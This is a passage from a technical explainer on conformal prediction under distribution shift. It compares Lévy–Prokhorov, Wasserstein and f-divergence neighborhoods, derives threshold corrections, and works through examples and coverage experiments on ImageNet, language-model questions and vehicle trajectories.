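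For bounded scores, the danger is instead that adding r to the empirical quantile can make the prediction set vacuous. A score of one minus a probability can't exceed 1, so if the empirical quantile is 0.98 and r is 0.03, the threshold is 1.01 and the set includes every label. A level correction can only select a higher calibration score, which is normally still below 1.

### A thousand calibration samples from ImageNet

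Long and colleagues tested these thresholds without a distribution shift, using a standard image classifier, ResNet-152, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 1,000 images at random for calibration and measured coverage on the other 49,000. The score was one minus the classifier's probability for the true label. Both α and δ were 0.1, so at least 90% of trials should reach 90% coverage.

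| Method | Mean coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Mean number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 90.1% | 54.7% | 1.8 |
| Hoeffding | 93.4% | 100.0% | 2.7 |
| Exact | 91.2% | 90.4% | 2.0 |
| Bernstein | 92.7% | 99.6% | 2.4 |
| Tuned r = 0.02 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 2.3 |
| Tuned r = 0.03 | 93.5% | 96.5% | 3.0 (63.1 with vacuous sets) |

Ordinary split conformal prediction met its target for average coverage, but its coverage fell below 90% in almost half the trials. The exact correction fixed this with prediction sets that had 0.2 more labels per image. The Hoeffding correction reached 90% coverage in every trial, more often than the user required, but its sets were 50% larger than the ordinary ones. In 6% of trials with r = 0.03, the threshold exceeded 1 and the prediction sets contained all 1,000 labels.

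Two other tasks gave nearly the same success rates. Split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage in 55.7% of trials on multiple-choice questions answered by the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and in 55.4% of trials on predictions of where a vehicle would be in six seconds. The exact correction succeeded in 89.1% and 89.0% of trials, respectively, close enough to 90% that the difference could be chance.

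The Beta distribution predicts this agreement because it depends only on the rank and the sample size. It gives 51.5% for the 901st score and 55.7% for the 902nd, so the experiments probably used the 902nd for the ordinary method. The trials confirm the arithmetic, but they don't test robustness to a shift because every calibration sample came from the same pool as its test data.

The tasks differed more in how well a value correction worked. Each question had only four possible answers, and many scores were close to 1, so a radius of 0.003 produced vacuous sets in 16% of trials. For the vehicles, the score was the prediction error in meters, which has no upper limit. A radius of 3 m gave prediction regions that extended 26.9 m from the predicted position on average, almost the same as the 26.8 m from the Hoeffding correction. Both corrections succeeded in every trial. The exact correction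 needed only 24.8 m, compared with 24.0 m for the ordinary method.

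## How do these shifts differ from those in an f-divergence ball?

Optimal-transport distances measure how far probability mass moves. An f-divergence compares the probabilities that the calibration distribution P and the test distribution Q give to the same points, regardless of the distance between points. Cauchois and colleagues based their robust prediction sets on f-divergence balls, which suit some shifts much better than Lévy–Prokhorov balls and others much worse.

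### Comparing weights instead of distances

The density ratio at a point is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P, or the ratio of the two densities if the data are continuous. An f-divergence averages some function f of this ratio over points drawn from P:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)].

The function f is convex and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative and is zero when Q = P. The f-divergence ball of radius r contains every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ r. Three choices of f are common.

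| Divergence | f(t) | Cost per unit of mass on new points |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t log t | infinite |
| χ² | (t − 1)² | infinite |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | ½ |

New points are those where P has no mass, so the density ratio there is infinite and the average over P misses them. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) and *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) both extend the definition by adding the mass on new points multiplied by the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. For total variation, each unit of mass that moves to a new point adds ½ at that point and ½ at the point it left. In the five-temperature example, where 0.8 of the mass moved to new values, the total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, as before.

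In the hospital example, the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 35%. The density ratio is 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17, for every older patient and 0.65/0.70, or about 0.93, for every younger one. The χ² divergence is therefore 0.3 × (1/6)² + 0.7 × (1/14)², or about 0.012. The KL divergence is about 0.006, and the total variation distance is 0.05. These values don't depend on how much the two groups of patients differ.

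### A correction to the level only

Suppose a threshold covers a share β of the calibration distribution, and an adversary wants to reduce this to z. Because f is convex, the cheapest way is to multiply the weight of every covered point by the same factor, z/β, and the weight of every uncovered point by (1 − z)/(1 − β). The resulting divergence is

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

The worst-case coverage in the ball is the smallest z for which this is at most r. This coverage depends on β but not on the values of the scores. Cauchois and colleagues conclude that the lowest safe threshold is an ordinary quantile of P, at a level that depends only on f, r and α. An f-divergence ball therefore requires a level correction but no value correction.

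For χ², the expression above simplifies to (β − z)²/(β(1 − β)). If a threshold misses a share a of the data without a shift, the worst shift in the ball raises this share to

a + √(r·a(1 − a)).

For total variation the result is a + r, the same as in a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ε = 0 and ρ = r. Cauchois and colleagues give the χ² formula with an extra factor of 2 under the root. Their formula is for f(t) = ½(t − 1)², which they also call the χ² divergence, so a radius of 0.01 in their formula corresponds to 0.02 here.

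With r = 0.01 and a 90% target, the χ² ball requires the 92.6% quantile. With 1,000 calibration scores and the usual finite-sample correction, that is the 928th smallest score.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study how to plan safe routes among moving vehicles and pedestrians. They write the correction for each kind of ball as a margin added to the ordinary threshold, which they note is a simplification. For a W∞ ball the margin is always ε, while for an f-divergence ball it is the gap between two quantiles, which depends on the scores.

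A pure level correction has the practical advantage of not requiring a Lipschitz constant. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to both distributions never increases an f-divergence. A radius that holds for the data therefore also holds for the scores, even if the score function is steep or discontinuous.

### Two small shifts

Suppose a thermometer records temperatures in tenths of a degree, and a faulty replacement adds exactly 0.01 to every reading. The W∞ distance is 0.01, so a small correction to the values is enough. But no test reading coincides with any calibration reading, so the KL and χ² divergences are infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. An offset of 5.01 degrees would give the same KL, χ² and total variation values.

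This example relies on a grid. If the readings vary continuously, with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.1, adding 0.01 to them produces a KL divergence of only 0.005. But the divergence can become large again when the data have many coordinates. For example, a camera's image of a fixed scene might have 150,528 values, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. If the whole image becomes brighter by 0.01, the KL divergences of the individual values add up to about 750, while the W∞ distance in the sup-norm is still 0.01.

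Now suppose the data take only two values, 10 units apart, and their probabilities change from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.49 and 0.51. The χ² divergence is 2 × 0.01²/0.50 = 0.0004. The W∞ distance is 10, because 1% of the mass has to move 10 units. A W∞ ball that large also contains the distribution with all the mass on one value, so it offers little useful protection. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball that allows outliers contains the new distribution with ε = 0 and ρ = 0.01.

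A Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ε = ρ = 0.01 contains the shift in both the thermometer and the two-point example. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ε = 0 and ρ = ½√r contains any χ² ball of radius r, because a χ² divergence of at most r implies a total variation distance of at most ½√r by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. No χ² ball contains even a tiny Lévy–Prokhorov ball, because the latter includes distributions with mass on new points, and their χ² divergence is infinite.

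Containing more shifts can be a disadvantage because it can require a higher quantile. For r = 0.01, the bound gives ρ = 0.05. With a 90% coverage target, the Lévy–Prokhorov ball then requires the 95% quantile, while the χ² ball requires only the 92.6% quantile.

### Do f-divergences exclude all new points?

Aolaritei and colleagues say a key limitation of f-divergences is that they allow only absolutely continuous shifts. A shift from P to Q is absolutely continuous if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Loosely, Q puts no mass on new points.

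Distributions in a KL or χ² ball around P cannot put mass where P has none, because either divergence would then be infinite. Total variation is also an f-divergence, as Aolaritei and colleagues note, but its ball does allow such shifts. A total-variation ball of radius 0.02 lets 2% of the mass move anywhere, including to places where P has none.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* lists several divergences besides total variation that can stay finite when Q puts mass on new points, including KL with P and Q swapped. If 98% of the test data still follow P and 2% lie on new points, the swapped divergence is −log 0.98, or about 0.02. But it is infinite if Q has no mass on some event that was possible under P, so the faulty thermometer is still outside every such ball.

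Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. *Distributionally Robust Variance Minimization* (2020) sets every f-divergence to infinity when Q is not absolutely continuous. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2025) defines f-divergences only for absolutely continuous pairs. Such definitions make the claim true automatically, but the resulting "total variation" is no longer the ordinary distance, which is 1 for the faulty thermometer.

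Much of the literature on distributionally robust optimization assumes absolute continuity even where the divergence doesn't require it. This assumption simplifies computation. If P puts all its mass on finitely many points, finding the worst case only requires choosing new weights for those points, which is a finite-dimensional convex problem.

The theorem in the 2020 version of *Robust Validation* assumes that f(t)/t grows without limit. This excludes total variation, although Aolaritei and colleagues cite the work as covering it. The theorem's formula for the level is still correct for total variation whenever r is below α.

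In a KL or χ² ball, every Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, so the adversary can make existing errors more common but can't create new ones. For example, if the true label's score never exceeds 3 under P, it never exceeds 3 under any Q in the ball.

### From data to scores

The divergence between two data distributions can be infinite even when their scores have almost the same distribution. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand from temperature, and its prediction changes by 5 megawatts per degree. Its errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 megawatts at every temperature. The faulty thermometer shifts each prediction by 0.05 megawatts, or 0.005 standard deviations. The χ² divergence between the old and new distributions is infinite for the pairs of temperature and demand, but it is about 0.000025 for the error and at most that for the absolute error,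 which is the score.

f-divergence and optimal transport balls therefore differ most in data space. Cauchois and colleagues place their ball around the distribution of the scores, so their guarantee also covers shifts like this one, whose divergence in data space is infinite. Even when the divergence in data space is finite, it can be much larger than the radius needed to maintain coverage. In their experiment with the airfoil measurements, reweighting the test data produced a χ² divergence of 3.65, but a radius of 0.01 was enough to raise average coverage above the 95% target.

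The divergence between the calibration and test score distributions can also be infinite. If calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every score rises by 0.05 at test time, then 5% of the test scores exceed 1, where there are no calibration scores. The KL and χ² divergences are therefore infinite, while the total variation distance is 0.05.

A ball in score space also makes the radius harder to choose. A Lipschitz constant converts a limit on pixel noise into a local radius for the scores, but no comparable rule converts that limit into a χ² radius. When Aolaritei and colleagues compared their method with the χ² method on noisy images, they had to tune the χ² radius separately for each combination of noise and wrong labels, whereas their own method used the same multiplier, k = 2, for all of them.

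### A target of 99% instead of 90%

The balls also have different effects when the user asks for higher coverage. The next table shows how much the share of missed labels can rise within each ball at a fixed threshold. The three radii have almost the same effect when the threshold misses 10% of labels without a shift.

| Missed without a shift | Total variation, r = 0.03 | χ², r = 0.01 | KL, r = 0.005 |
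|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 13% | 13.1% |
| 1% | 4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Total variation adds three percentage points to the error in every row. Under χ², the increase is smaller when the original error is smaller, because χ² penalizes large density ratios. The adversary can raise the share of missed labels from 10% to 13% by multiplying their weight by 1.3. Raising it from 1% to 4% would require multiplying their weight by 4, which gives a χ² divergence of about 0.09, nine times the radius.

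The total-variation ball rules out any coverage guarantee above 97%, as does an outlier fraction of 3%. With the χ² ball, a 99% target requires the 99.6% quantile and at least 261 calibration scores, compared with 99 when there is no shift.

In general, there is a minimum error rate if the divergence can stay finite when the shifted distribution puts mass where P has none. Even if the threshold covers everything that P can produce, the adversary can put some mass beyond it and stay within the ball. If the divergence becomes infinite, as it does for KL and χ², every coverage target below 100% is attainable. Ai and Ren draw the same distinction but give the condition for total variation as α ≥ r/2. The function they use to define total variation, ½|t − 1|, gives α ≥ r instead.

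High coverage targets are attainable with a χ² ball because the ball excludes the shifts that would prevent them. For example, if 3% of test labels are wrong in a way that never occurred during calibration, the χ² divergence is infinite and the guarantee does not apply. Coverage can then be about 97%, even though the user calibrated for 99%.

### Matching the neighborhood to the shift

The following table compares three shifts for the earlier exponential scores and a 90% coverage target. The threshold without a shift is 2.30. Each entry is the threshold for the smallest ball of its kind that contains the shift, and "none" means no finite threshold achieves the target.

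| Shift | Lévy–Prokhorov | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 0.1 | 2.40 | 3.27 | 4.10 |
| Share of older patients rises from 30 to 50% | none | 3.58 | 3.95 |
| 2% of scores jump to one very high value | 2.53 | none | none |

The middle row uses only the change in proportions and assumes nothing about how the groups' scores differ.

#### Changed proportions

The hospital example favors f-divergences. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball must have ρ = 0.2 to contain the shift, which is too large for a 90% target. The χ² divergence is only 0.19, since no group's weight changes by more than a factor of 5/3. With that bound on the divergence, the 97.2% quantile is enough no matter how badly the model performs on older patients. A user who knows the factor 5/3 can use the lower 94% quantile, which is 2.81 for these scores, because the share of missed labels can grow by at most that factor.

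Many real shifts resemble this one. Cauchois and colleagues describe a population as a mixture of subgroups. If the prediction sets reach the target coverage in every subgroup, they also reach it in any new mixture of those subgroups. Rare subgroups are likely to have the worst scores, because training a model on average error gives them little weight.

Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius from the calibration data. They consider large slices of the input space, such as the region between two parallel planes, that each contain at least a third of the data. They find the threshold that achieves the target coverage even in the worst slices, then calculate the radius that would produce that threshold. The resulting ball also contains shifts with the same divergence that don't correspond to any slice, including changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Aolaritei and colleagues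 have no comparable procedure for choosing ε and ρ and leave it to future work.

Cauchois and colleagues call their method heuristic, since future data need not vary the way current data do. But it worked on the rebuilt image benchmarks, where the shift was real and they chose the radius without using the new test set. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images with a 95% target, and 80% of the new ImageNet images with a 90% target. All three of their ways of choosing the slices improved coverage without making the prediction sets much larger.

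Ai and Ren argue that a single f-divergence ball for inputs and labels together can be overly conservative. If the new proportions of inputs are observable, the calibration scores can be reweighted to match them. Ai and Ren estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabeled test inputs. An f-divergence ball then has to cover only changes in the relation between inputs and labels. In the hospital, the scores of older patients would get a weight of 5/3 and those of younger patients a weight of 5/7. If the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same, the weighted 90% quantile would need no further correction for the shift. But reweighting fails if the test data include a kind of patient that the calibration data lack, and the weights are hard to estimate when the inputs have many coordinates.

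#### Sensor noise

When every score rises by 0.1, the χ² ball needs a radius of 0.105 to include the shift. A ball that large also includes far worse shifts, which concentrate the extra weight on the highest scores. The Lévy–Prokhorov threshold is much lower because it accounts for each score moving only slightly, but this requires a reliable bound on the change in the score. If the only available Lipschitz constant were ten times too large, the value correction would be 1 instead of 0.1, and the threshold would be 3.30, about as high as the χ² one.

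#### Contamination

Outliers of a new kind require a total-variation ball or a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with positive ρ. Whether a wrong label counts as new depends on the calibration data. Suppose 0.5% of the calibration labels are wrong, and the share rises to 2% in the test data while the kinds of mistake stay the same. Only the proportions change, so the χ² divergence is finite, about 0.045. But the weight of the wrong labels has quadrupled, which χ² penalizes heavily. For a 90% coverage target, the χ² ball requires roughly the 95% quantile, whereas a total-variation ball with r = 0.015 requires only the 91.5% quantile.

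#### Mixed shifts

These shifts often occur together in deployment. Rahaman and colleagues study traffic, where a denser road changes both how often certain situations arise and how each driver behaves. They train a generative model to produce synthetic trajectories for a given traffic density, then calibrate on trajectories generated for the density the vehicle currently observes. This accounts for most of the shift, so the Lévy–Prokhorov ball only has to cover the remaining difference between synthetic and real trajectories and need not be large. Optimal transport suits this difference because a generated trajectory can be within centimeters of a real one without coinciding with it.

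## What if only the average displacement is bounded?

A W∞ ball limits how far each point can move, and a Lévy–Prokhorov ball limits how many points can move further than ε. A W_p ball with finite p only requires the mean p-th power of the distance moved to be at most θ^p, so a few points may move far if most stay put.

If one of five hundred temperature readings jumps from 5 to 20 °C and the others stay the same, the W∞ distance is 15 degrees, the W_2 distance is 15/√500, or about 0.67 degrees, and the W_1 distance is 15/500, or 0.03 degrees. A W_1 ball of radius 0.03 contains this shift, and also one in which fifty readings rise by 0.3 degrees and one in which all five hundred rise by 0.03. For a fixed radius θ, the W_p ball shrinks as p grows.

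Below, θ is in the units of the score. If the score is k-Lipschitz, multiplying a W_p radius in the data by k gives θ, as with W∞.

### The cheapest way to lower coverage

Suppose an adversary wants to lower coverage at a fixed threshold q. Scores above q are already misses, so moving them doesn't help. Moving a covered score x just past q uses (q − x)^p of the budget per unit of probability mass, and moving it further uses more without lowering coverage further. The adversary therefore starts with the covered scores closest to q and works downward until the budget θ^p runs out.

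Let u be the distance below q at which this happens. All scores between q − u and q end up just above q, so coverage falls from F(q) to F(q − u). If the scores have density f(x), u solves

∫ (q − x)^p f(x) dx = θ^p, with the integral running from q − u to q.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove a general version of this result. The worst-case probability of any closed set of bad outcomes equals the original probability of a larger set, which also includes every point near enough for the worst-case shift to move it into the bad set.

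For scores, the proof is short. Take any coupling of a calibration score S₁ and a test score S₂ that stays within the budget. Let d be the distance from S₁ up to q, or zero if S₁ already exceeds q. Then

1{S₂ > q} ≤ |S₁ − S₂|^p/u^p + max(0, 1 − d^p/u^p),

where the left-hand side is 1 if S₂ is a miss and 0 otherwise. If S₂ is a miss, it is at least d away from S₁, so the right-hand side is at least 1. If S₂ is covered, the left-hand side is 0 and the inequality is trivial. Now average both sides. The first term on the right averages at most θ^p/u^p. By the definition of u, the second averages P(S₁ > q − u) − θ^p/u^p. The budget terms cancel, so the share of misses is at most P(S₁ > q − u), and coverage is at least F(q − u).

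At a given threshold, a W_p ball of radius θ is therefore exactly as harmful as a W∞ ball of the larger radius u. If the density is roughly constant at f just below the threshold, the integral is f·u^(p+1)/(p + 1), which gives

u = ((p + 1)θ^p/f)^(1/(p+1)).

The loss of coverage is fu, or

((p + 1)(fθ)^p)^(1/(p+1)).

For p = 1 this is √(2fθ). As p grows it approaches fθ, the loss in a W∞ ball of radius θ.

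Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so f = 1, and the threshold is 0.90. With a W_1 radius of θ = 0.0002, u is √0.0004 = 0.02. The adversary moves the scores between 0.88 and 0.90 just past the threshold. This moves 2% of the mass by 0.01 on average, so the average displacement over all the mass is 0.0002, the full radius. Coverage falls from 90% to 88%. In a W∞ ball of the same radius, it would fall by only 0.02 percentage points, a hundredth as much. The W_1 loss grows with the square root of the radius, so halving the loss requires a radius a quarter as large.

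The same rule works for a finite sample. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) use it in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* for decisions that must satisfy a constraint with a given probability under every distribution in a W_1 ball. The adversary moves the data points nearest the unsafe region first, and moves only part of the last point's mass if the budget doesn't cover all of it.

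In the camera example, 31 of the thousand calibration scores lie between 0.78 and the threshold of 0.83. If they are evenly spread, they have to rise by about 0.025 on average to pass the threshold, or 0.0008 averaged over all thousand scores. Coverage then falls to 87%, the same as when noise raised every score by 0.05. The noise moved the scores more than sixty times as far on average, but most of that movement was in scores far from the threshold.

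### The threshold that restores coverage

Let q₀ be the (1 − α)-quantile of the calibration distribution. A threshold t is high enough if the adversary's budget runs out before reaching scores below q₀. For a continuous distribution, the lowest such threshold solves

∫ (t − x)^p f(x) dx = θ^p, with the integral running from q₀ to t.

Liu, Wang and Wang state this formula for every finite p in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) and credit it to a 2022 paper. They write it in terms of value-at-risk, the financial term for a quantile of losses. If the density is about f just above q₀, the earlier formula for u gives the correction t − q₀, which is √(2θ/f) for p = 1. In the uniform example, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.92. To bring coverage down to 90%, the adversary would now have to move all the scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which uses the whole budget.

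The following table applies both formulas to the exponential scores, with θ = 0.1 and a 90% target.

| Neighborhood | Worst coverage at 2.303 | Threshold for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| W_1 | 72.8% | 4.14 |
| W_2 | 82.2% | 3.01 |
| W_4 | 86.1% | 2.65 |
| W_10 | 88.0% | 2.49 |
| W∞ | 88.9% | 2.40 |

The threshold rises by 0.1 if no score can move more than 0.1, but by 1.84 if 0.1 limits only the average move. Only a tenth of the scores are above 2.303, so the adversary can leave the rest in place and move this group much farther than 0.1 on average.

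For every p, the worst shift raises the scores between q₀ and t to t and leaves the rest unchanged. Only the largest possible t depends on p. A user who has both a W_1 and a W_2 radius can therefore use the lower of the two thresholds. *Robust distortion riskmetrics over Bregman–Wasserstein balls and their intersections* (Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard, 2026) proves a similar result for a family of distances that includes W_2 as well as distances that penalize upward and downward moves differently.

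This worst shift leaves an empty gap between q₀ and t, which may be implausible in practice. Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard also study balls restricted to unimodal distributions, which have a single peak and no such gap. The adversary must then also raise neighboring quantiles, which uses more of the budget. In their example based on an insurance portfolio, this restriction made the worst-case quantiles in a W_2 ball considerably less extreme.

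With a W_p ball, every coverage target below 100% has a finite threshold, because the radius limits how far more than a share α of the scores can move. An outlier fraction above α, by contrast, makes the threshold infinite. The finite threshold may still be too high to be useful. For the exponential scores with a W_1 radius of 0.1, a 99% target requires a threshold of 15.6, compared with 4.6 without a shift.

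When scores have a maximum, a finite threshold can still produce vacuous sets. In the camera example, scores cannot exceed 1, and the highest tenth lie between 0.83 and 1. Raising all of these to 1 increases the average score by at most 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.017. Any W_1 radius above 0.017 therefore requires a threshold of at least 1, which admits every label. If the noise raises every score by 0.05, the W_1 distance is 0.05, about three times that radius. The W∞ ball that contains the same noise requires a threshold of only 0.83 + 0.05 = 0.88.

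### A bound from the highest density

The exact loss of coverage depends on the density just below the threshold. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use a simpler bound that holds at every threshold q:

|F_P(q) − F_Q(q)| ≤ √(2L·W_1(P, Q)).

Here L is an upper bound on the density of the calibration scores. They credit the inequality to a 2011 paper by Ross and use it to train models whose coverage degrades less under a shift. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) builds on it to study coverage at individual inputs.

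Suppose the adversary moves a mass m past the threshold. Since the density is at most L, this mass must have come from a stretch at least m/L long. Its average distance from the threshold was at least m/(2L), so moving it adds at least m²/(2L) to the average displacement. If the average displacement is at most θ, then m is at most √(2Lθ). The same argument for other values of p gives the earlier formula with L in place of f. It also applies to mass moved in the opposite direction, from a stretch above the threshold, so the bound covers increases in coverage as well.

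The bound is tight in the uniform example. With L = 1 and θ = 0.0002, it equals 0.02, and the adversary can bring the loss arbitrarily close to that value by placing the moved scores just above the threshold.

For other distributions, the bound can be loose because the density may peak far from the threshold. The exponential density is 1 at zero but only 0.1 at the 90% threshold. For θ = 0.01, the bound allows a coverage loss of 14 percentage points, while the exact worst-case loss is 4.8 points. Using L alone, a user would conclude that no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage, although a threshold of 2.79 does.

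If L is known, the user can apply the bound as a level correction by setting ρ = √(2Lθ) in the rank formula for total variation, with nothing added to the score. With a thousand uniform scores and θ = 0.0002, the threshold is the 921st smallest score, the same as for 2% outliers.

The square root disappears if we average over all coverage targets instead of fixing one. Correia and Louizos prove that the average gap between coverage with and without the shift is at most L·W_1. In the uniform example, this average is exactly 0.0002, but the gap at the 90% target is a hundred times larger, because the shift affects only targets between 88 and 90% and affects 90% most. A small average gap therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap at a particular target.

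Another way to get a linear bound is to measure the distance in units of coverage. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) considers shifts that keep the distribution of coverage over calibration samples within a given W_1 distance of the usual Beta distribution. Average coverage then changes by at most that distance, because the means of two distributions never differ by more than their W_1 distance. This needs no density bound, but the user has to know how much the shift can affect coverage, which is harder to infer from a sensor's specifications than a limit on movement.

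### Why a density condition is needed

Without a limit on the density, coverage can fall sharply even when the W_1 radius is tiny. Suppose the scores are rounded, the threshold is 0.83, and a fifth of the calibration scores are exactly 0.83. Raising each of these by a millionth moves the scores by only 0.0000002 on average, but coverage falls from 90% to 70%. An even smaller rise would reduce coverage just as much, so no bound that depends only on θ can hold for every distribution.

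In this case, a small increase in the threshold is enough to fix the problem. If the user raises it by 0.001, the adversary has to move each of those scores by at least 0.001. The same budget is then enough to move only 0.02% of the mass, so coverage stays above 89.9%.

A low density causes the opposite problem, a large increase in the threshold. Suppose exactly 90% of the scores are at or below 0.83 and the rest are above 0.95, so that 0.83 is the right threshold without a shift. If the adversary raises even a tiny fraction of the covered scores past 0.95, the coverage at 0.83 might still be 89.99%, but restoring 90% requires raising the threshold by at least 0.12, however small θ is. An upper bound on the density therefore limits the loss of coverage, while a lower bound just above the quantile limits the increase in the threshold.

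The threshold also has an upper limit that requires no density condition. The (1 − α)-quantile is never higher than the average of the highest fraction α of the scores, known in finance as the expected shortfall. A shift of W_p radius θ can raise this average by at most θ/α^(1/p). For the exponential scores and a 90% target, the highest tenth averages 3.30. With a W_1 radius of 0.1, the limit is 4.30, close to the exact threshold of 4.14. With a radius of 0.01, it is 3.40, far above the exact 2.79. Liu, Wang and Wang prove that for p > 1 the limit is exact only if all the scores in the highest tenth are equal.

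### Wasserstein balls inside Lévy–Prokhorov balls

Markov's inequality connects an average displacement with the two parameters of a Lévy–Prokhorov ball. If the average p-th power of the distance moved is at most θ^p, the share of the mass that moves further than ε is at most (θ/ε)^p. Every distribution in the W_p ball of radius θ therefore lies in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball (ε, ρ) with

ρ = (θ/ε)^p,

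and this holds for every ε > 0.

A user with a W_p radius can thus apply any method for Lévy–Prokhorov balls, including the rank formula for a finite calibration sample. The two-level guarantee of Long and colleagues, which they state only for W∞ and Lévy–Prokhorov balls, extends to W_p balls in the same way. None of these guarantees requires a density condition, and the density affects only which ε gives the lowest threshold.

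The threshold for a given ε is the quantile at level 1 − α + (θ/ε)^p, plus ε. A small ε keeps the value correction low but increases the outlier fraction, and a large ε does the reverse. For p = 1 and a density of about f above the quantile, the total correction is roughly

θ/(εf) + ε.

This is lowest at ε = √(θ/f), where the two terms are equal and add up to 2√(θ/f). The exact correction is √(2θ/f), so going through the Lévy–Prokhorov ball makes the correction about 41% larger. In the uniform example, the correction is 0.028 instead of 0.020, and the threshold is 0.928 instead of 0.920. The relative difference shrinks for higher p, to 31% for p = 2 and 9% for p = 10.

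This is a small penalty, considering how much larger the Lévy–Prokhorov ball is. With the best ε in the uniform example, the ball allows every score to rise by 0.014, which is seventy times the average displacement allowed in the W_1 ball. But most scores are too far from the threshold for such a small rise to affect coverage.

The user should choose ε before looking at the calibration scores, because the rank argument requires a rank fixed in advance. A rough guess is good enough. For a thousand uniform scores with θ = 0.0002, choosing ε = 0.02 gives ρ = 0.01, and the threshold is the 911th smallest score plus 0.02, or about 0.930 on average, compared with 0.929 for the best ε.

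The reverse conversion, from a Lévy–Prokhorov ball to a Wasserstein ball that contains it, is much looser. If outliers can move any distance, no W_p ball of finite radius contains a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ > 0. If scores are between 0 and 1, no outlier can move further than 1, so the ball (ε, ρ) lies in the W_1 ball of radius ε + ρ. The camera's ball (0.05, 0.02) therefore lies in a W_1 ball of radius 0.07, but that is four times the radius at which the prediction sets become vacuous. Using the Lévy–Prokhorov ball directly gives the same camera a threshold of 0.91.

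## Can the Wasserstein distance be measured and reduced instead?

A threshold for a W_1 ball must allow for the worst shift in the ball, but the actual shift may be much milder. In the exponential example, a W_1 radius of 0.1 requires a threshold of 4.14, but if every score rises by 0.1, a threshold of 2.40 is enough. One can instead estimate how the test scores differ from the calibration scores, reduce the difference, and then use an ordinary quantile with no added margin. To reduce the difference, Xu and colleagues change how the model is trained, while Correia and Louizos reweight the calibration scores.

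Measuring the distance directly requires labeled test data, but a user with a few hundred labeled test examples could calibrate on them and get the ordinary conformal guarantee. Both methods are therefore for users without such labels. Xu and colleagues use labeled data from several earlier environments, and Correia and Louizos use unlabeled test inputs.

### Why not total variation?

Earlier work bounded the change in coverage by the total variation distance. Xu and colleagues object that this distance doesn't depend on where the two distributions differ. In their example, the calibration scores are uniform between 0 and 1. One shift moves the scores above 0.95 into the range from 0.90 to 0.95, and another moves the scores above 0.96 to below 0.04. The first shift has a slightly larger total variation distance (0.05 compared with 0.04) but a much smaller W_1 distance (0.0025 compared with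 0.0384). At a 90% target, the first shift leaves coverage unchanged, while the second raises it to 94%.

They also compared the two distances on six real datasets by measuring each one's rank correlation with the coverage gap, the absolute difference between actual and target coverage, averaged over targets from 10% to 90%. The correlation was 0.57 to 0.90 for the W_1 distance, and it was higher than the correlation for total variation on five of the six datasets.

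### Separating inputs from labels

Suppose a hospital admits more older patients and also introduces a treatment that shortens their stays. The first change affects the inputs (covariate shift), and the second affects the relation between inputs and labels (concept shift). Xu and colleagues separate the two with an intermediate distribution M, which contains the scores the new patients would have had under the old treatment. If P and Q are the calibration and test score distributions, the triangle inequality gives

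W_1(P, Q) ≤ W_1(P, M) + W_1(M, Q).

The likelihood-ratio weights of Tibshirani and colleagues turn P into M, so the first term is zero if the weights are correct. The second term depends on how the model's errors change under the new relation, so reducing it requires a different model.

Weighting can also increase the W_1 distance. If the new inputs are easier to predict but the new relation between inputs and outputs raises the errors, the two effects partly cancel, and weighting removes only the helpful one. Xu and colleagues found that this happened on traffic data from Seattle.

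They also bound each term by a distance in the data. The coverage gap is at most

√(2L(κ·W_X + η·W_Y)),

which is the earlier square-root bound with the two terms inserted. L is the highest density of the calibration scores, W_X is the W_1 distance between the input distributions, and W_Y is the W_1 distance between the labels that the old and new relations give to the test inputs. The constant κ is the Lipschitz constant of the score as a function of the input under the old relation. The constant η is the largest ratio of a difference in scores to a difference in labels, over all pairs of inputs.

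Unfortunately, η is often infinite. Suppose the old relation gives one input the label 10, the new relation gives another input the same label, and the model predicts 10 and 12. The labels don't differ but the errors do, so the ratio has no upper limit. We can avoid this by comparing each test input only with itself. If its label changes by d, the absolute error changes by at most d, so W_1(M, Q) is at most the average change in the label. (Like the original bound, this treats the label as a function of the input, without noise.)

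### Training on several sources

Xu and colleagues want to reduce the second term before seeing any test labels, so they assume that the test distribution is a mixture of k training distributions (sources) in unknown proportions. The sources might be ten road segments. The W_1 distance for a mixture is at most the weighted average of the distances for its parts, so it is enough to make the distance small for every source.

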